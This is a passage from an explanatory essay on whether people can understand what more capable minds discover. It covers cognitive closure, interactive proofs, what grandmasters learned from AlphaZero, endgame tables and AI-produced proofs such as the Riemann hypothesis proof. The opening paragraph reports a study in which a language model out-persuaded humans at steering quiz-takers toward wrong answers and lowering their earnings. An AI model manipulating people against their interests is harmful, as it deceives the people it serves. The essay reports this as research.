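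An experiment that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues reported in 2025 comes closer. Participants earned money for answering quiz questions correctly, while either a language model or a paid human persuader tried to influence their answers. The model was better at steering people towards wrong answers, which reduced their earnings. However, the human persuaders weren't trained experts, and the participants didn't know they were acting against their own interests. Nobody seems to have compared AI with experienced negotiators or fraudsters when the person being persuaded has a lot to lose, so this half of the prediction remains open.

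### Work without an answer key

AI hasn't yet reached the human level in some kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

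This is one organisation's judgement of its own kind of work, and it measures where AI is now, not how good such work could be. Epoch's employees aren't at the limit of research skill, just as HAWK's reviewers weren't at the limit of codebreaking skill. A research report, unlike an attack on a cipher, can't be tested by whether it works.

Epoch found that the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If a model can't recognise a better report, running it a thousand times faster or in a thousand copies will produce more reports but won't help it choose the best one.

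## Could people understand whatever a more capable mind discovers?

People may also have trouble judging a more capable mind's work, because they might have an answer without being able to tell why it is right. Deutsch thinks people could come to understand anything such a mind discovers, but others suspect that there are some truths people can't understand.

"Understand" covers several different abilities. In the third century, Diophantus noticed that 65 is a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². It is also 5 × 13, and both 5 (2² + 1²) and 13 (3² + 2²) are sums of two squares. Multiplying two such numbers always gives another one, because

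(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

*Carrying out a computation* requires the least understanding. A clerk can put 2, 1, 3 and 2 into the formula and get 65 on both sides without knowing what the formula is for. *Checking a result* requires more. A student who multiplies out the brackets can be certain that the two sides always match and still have no idea why.

*Following an explanation* shows a person why the formula holds. The pair (*a*, *b*) can be treated as a point on a grid, at a distance of √(*a*² + *b*²) from the centre. Multiplying the points (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) as complex numbers gives (*ac* − *bd*, *ad* + *bc*), and the distance of this new point from the centre is the product of the other two distances. Squaring the distances gives the formula. *Finding it oneself* is harder still, and many people who can follow this explanation would never have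 thought of it.

Deutsch's claim is about following explanations, while universality guarantees only that people can carry out computations.

### Truths that might be closed to us

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn introduced the term *cognitive closure*. A mind is closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argues that neither introspection nor observation can give us the concept that connects neurons to experiences, because introspection shows us only experiences and observation only neurons. He doesn't think the connection is supernatural, and a different kind of mind might find it simple.

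Deutsch told Patel that Martin Rees suspects extraterrestrials might comprehend something that people can't, just as people can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes can't. If their brains were specially adapted to concepts that ours lack, adding hardware to a human brain wouldn't help. Deutsch rejects this suggestion as an appeal to the supernatural.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, pointed out a weakness in such comparisons. A monkey isn't baffled by physics, because it can't understand the questions, whereas people do understand the question of how brains produce consciousness. This is a good reply to McGinn's example. But any questions that people could never think of asking wouldn't baffle us either, and we would have no way of noticing them.

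Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argued in 2017 that McGinn confuses two kinds of limit. People who can't grasp a theory intuitively, a limit Vlerick and Boudry call psychological closure, may still be able to write it down, test it and use it. Nobody can picture a particle in two places at once, yet physicists can calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism correctly to more than ten significant figures. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming's suggestion that computers may have thoughts people can't think, just as there are wavelengths people can't see. But a thermal camera turns invisible wavelengths into a picture people can see, and tools may do something similar for difficult ideas.

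Vlerick and Boudry's distinction shows that we may be able to have a theory of something even if we can't imagine it. This supports Deutsch's view less than it might seem to, because a theory that people could write down and use might still explain nothing to them.

### The ant's notebooks

Branwen illustrates this with an ant that could perhaps understand human civilisation if given galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. He writes that the understanding would ultimately be in the notebooks and not in the ant, and he asks how anyone would have set the ant up to use them well.

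In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch attributes to Einstein the remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A physicist with a notebook can understand things she couldn't work out without one. This leaves open whether the ant's case is any different.

One way to find out is to replace the user and keep the notebooks. If another ant can take over at once, the first ant contributed only movement. Turing's clerk is just as easy to replace. But if a clerk who knows no physics takes over the physicist's notebook, the work stops. The physicist could also reconstruct much of her old notebook from memory and reasoning if she had to start with an empty one. Unlike the clerk, she can answer new questions and notice when a result looks wrong.

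A person with notebooks sometimes understands things they don't understand alone, provided their own knowledge guides how they use the notebooks. Mathematicians read long proofs this way. Because working memory is small, they summarize a group of lines as one idea, then a group of ideas as a larger one. If every ten items can become one, four rounds reduce a proof of 76,000 lines to about eight main ideas. The reader keeps those in mind and looks up the details when needed.

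This works only if a reader can summarise parts of the proof. If every line depends on thousands of unrelated earlier ones, the reader has to keep all of them in mind and is in the same position as the ant.

Logic also guarantees that some short statements have only enormously long proofs. Suppose we could compute, from the length of any provable statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A machine could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit, but Turing showed that no machine can decide this. So, in a given system of axioms, some provable statements would fit on a page but have proofs too long for any mind in this universe, human or AI, to read. But a mind that could consider a million items at once might understand shorter proofs that are still too complicated for us.

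### Checking a mind of unlimited power

People can check far more than they can follow. A theorem called IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir proved in 1990, supports this. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. IP is the class of problems whose answers a checker with limited time can verify by asking random questions of a prover that has unlimited computing power but may give false answers. The theorem shows that the two classes are the same.

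The central idea came from Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Suppose a prover states how many settings of the variables make a logical formula true. For the formula "A or B", three of the four settings do, but the prover claims that all four do.

1. The checker turns the formula into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "A or B" becomes A + B − AB, which is 1 for the three settings that work and 0 for the other. Adding up its values over all four settings gives the number of solutions.
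2. The checker asks the prover to add up the expression over both values of B but leave A as an unknown. The honest answer is A + 1. Its values at A = 0 and A = 1 add up to 3, so a prover who claims 4 must send something else, such as 2A + 1.
3. The checker picks a random number for A, say 5. The false expression gives 11, while the true one gives 6, so the prover now has to defend 11.
4. The checker asks for the original expression with A = 5 and B unknown. The honest answer is 5 − 4B, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. The prover needs 11, and so sends 5 + B.
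5. The checker picks a random number for B, say 7. The prover's expression gives 12. The checker works out A + B − AB directly, gets −23, and knows that the prover lied.

The lie fails because two different straight lines meet at most once, and the prover can't know in advance which number the checker will pick. Longer formulas produce curves that can meet more often, but the checker can choose from a very large range of numbers. With 100 variables, curves that meet at most 30 times, and 10¹⁸ numbers to choose from, a false claim survives at most three times in 10¹⁵. The checker needs only 100 rounds of questions, whereas counting the solutions directly would mean trying about 10³⁰ settings. (The full method uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers manageable.)

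Shamir extended the method to statements of the form "I have a move such that, whatever you reply, I have another move such that…". A person could therefore verify that one side can force a win in a complicated game of limited length, without learning how to play it.

The checker ends up with very good reason to believe the claim, but the conversation consists of random numbers and the values of expressions, and doesn't explain why the claim is true. Michael Ben-Or and colleagues showed in 1988 that, if secure encryption is possible, the prover can even arrange the conversation so that the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. People can therefore be practically certain of a claim without understanding why it is true. This kind of checking also works only for exactly stated claims, so it couldn't establish whether an AI's economic policy was wise.

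### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, so its ideas are a good test of whether people can learn from a mind that wasn't taught by people. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of those ideas and teach them to four top grandmasters, including former world champions.

The researchers looked for concepts in the activity of AlphaZero's network, treating each concept as a direction in the space of possible activity. They searched for the simplest direction that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. They kept only concepts containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They also tested whether another AI could learn each concept and use it to choose better moves.

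The grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried again with more positions. In one example, most players would capture a piece on the side of the board where the fighting was, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side.

All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its play, and their comments suggested they understood its plans. Schut and colleagues think people learn early which ideas are supposed to matter in which positions, while AlphaZero combines ideas without those assumptions.

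The study had only four players, so practice or luck could explain some of the improvement. A more important limitation is that Schut and colleagues discarded ideas that another AI couldn't learn, and their method could miss any concept that didn't correspond to a single direction in the network. The study shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman player knows, but the ideas it left out may be the ones people would find hardest.

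### Wins that nobody can explain

Chess also provides the best-known examples of correct results without an explanation. An endgame table lists the outcome of every position with only a few pieces. A program builds the table backwards by marking every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force a marked one, and so on until there are no more to mark. In 2012 a team at Moscow State University completed tables for up to seven pieces. The longest forced win in them takes 549 moves.

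Anyone can check an entry by confirming that it agrees with the entries for the positions one move later. But nobody has explained why the winning side has to shuffle its pieces for hundreds of moves before anything visibly changes. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of an earlier 262-move win that a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who had learned chess the day before.

People have explained parts of simpler tables. The grandmaster John Nunn studied five-piece tables and wrote books turning them into advice for players. The longer wins may have no pattern that anyone could summarise, and then there would be no explanation for people to miss. The table itself contains no explanation, and building it took no more insight than Turing's clerk needs. The 549-move win is therefore consistent with Deutsch's claim, which is only that people can understand whatever can be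 understood.

### Reading the proofs of 2026

The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 are a better test, because mathematicians expect a proof to contain ideas. Some of them soon became easier to read. After AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. The method takes time proportional to the number of possible links and uses no random choices. They wrote that the AI model 6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

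The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to understand. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called a kernel checks every step. According to the Hindustan Times article *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

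A kernel can't check whether the statement at the top of the file is really the Riemann hypothesis, so a person has to read that part. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains why the file's statements match the real problem and reports that two independent kernels found no errors.

Mathematicians therefore knew that the hypothesis was true before they knew why. Kevin Buzzard, who helped to verify the result, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that "we just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge was partly in the same position. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he conceded that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense". The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote on his blog, in Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts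 on RH* (2026), that a proof once needed an author who understood it, but that having a proof and understanding it are now separate.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in two shorter versions, one of 76,000 lines and a more readable one of 300,000. A reader spending five minutes on each line, eight hours a day, would need about 485 years for the original and just over two for the shortest version. The real time saving is probably smaller, because compressed code can be harder to follow. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) also reports that Alpöge admitted much of the original code was unnecessary, so its length was a poor measure of how difficult the ideas were.

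*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate, which contains much of the remaining difficulty, and two steps that mathematicians already understand well. The estimate limits how large certain sums over the prime numbers can get. The next step shows that if the hypothesis were false, these sums would exceed that limit somewhere. A known symmetry then completes the proof.

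The readable accounts by individual mathematicians have so far explained the familiar steps better than the estimate. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it rests on 13 hypotheses that it states but doesn't prove. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a much shorter derivation but leaves a key part of the estimate unproved. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes two fuller versions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of both, and no independent reviewer has checked either in full.

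A team in Zagreb examined the estimate in more depth. Its leader, Siniša Slijepčević, told srednja.hr in *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that the first summaries had covered only the most accessible 15 to 20 per cent of the proof. Several dozen AI agents then worked on the rest for four days, while mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep the work on track. He says that a professional mathematician could now read and check the whole proof, though this would probably take several years. He believes there is a more elegant proof that people could grasp intuitively, and his team is looking for it.

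Not everyone would call this understanding yet. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said mathematics is about the question "why?" and the proof doesn't answer it at all. He said this soon after the announcement, and the Zagreb account has since made the structure clearer. But a reader might still spend years confirming each line without seeing why the proof works.

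This is encouraging for Deutsch. In two weeks, people went from a proof that nobody could read to one that a specialist could work through in a few years. They relied heavily on AI, which he would count as using technology to catch up. But language models learn from human mathematics, so people are likely to be able to understand their ideas. Slijepčević's team found that some key steps depend on theorems by two Croatian mathematicians. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result used many things people had toyed with but hadn't put together. A mind that developed its own mathematics from nothing, as AlphaZero developed its own chess, would be a harder test of Deutsch's view.

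Even if people can understand any proof, they may not have time to understand them all. OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If each result took one mathematician six months to absorb, 100 mathematicians would need about three and a half years to absorb them all. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that proofs could arrive faster than people can review and process them. Deutsch's claim could then be true of each discovery even if people understood a shrinking share of the total.

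### What would count against Deutsch

To refute Deutsch, a counterexample would have to be an idea that another mind uses to explain things and solve new problems, but that people can't learn even with patient teaching, plenty of time and as much paper as they want. An unreadable proof isn't enough, because someone may later simplify it, and neither is an endgame table, because there may be nothing in it to understand.

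Schut and colleagues tested whether another AI could learn each concept before they taught it to grandmasters. A similar test could help researchers look for a limit on what unaided human minds can understand. Suppose they found a concept that several AIs of different designs could learn from a few examples and apply to unfamiliar problems, but that the best human experts still couldn't apply after years of study. That would be good evidence of such a limit, whatever its cause.

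Deutsch could still say that the experts lacked only memory or speed, and that a suitable device would supply what was missing. Researchers would then have to give the experts the device and repeat the ant test, replacing them with people who knew nothing about the subject. If the newcomers did just as well, the understanding would be in the device. Nobody seems to have reported such a case yet, but researchers haven't looked very hard, since those who teach people a machine's ideas start with the ones they expect people to learn.
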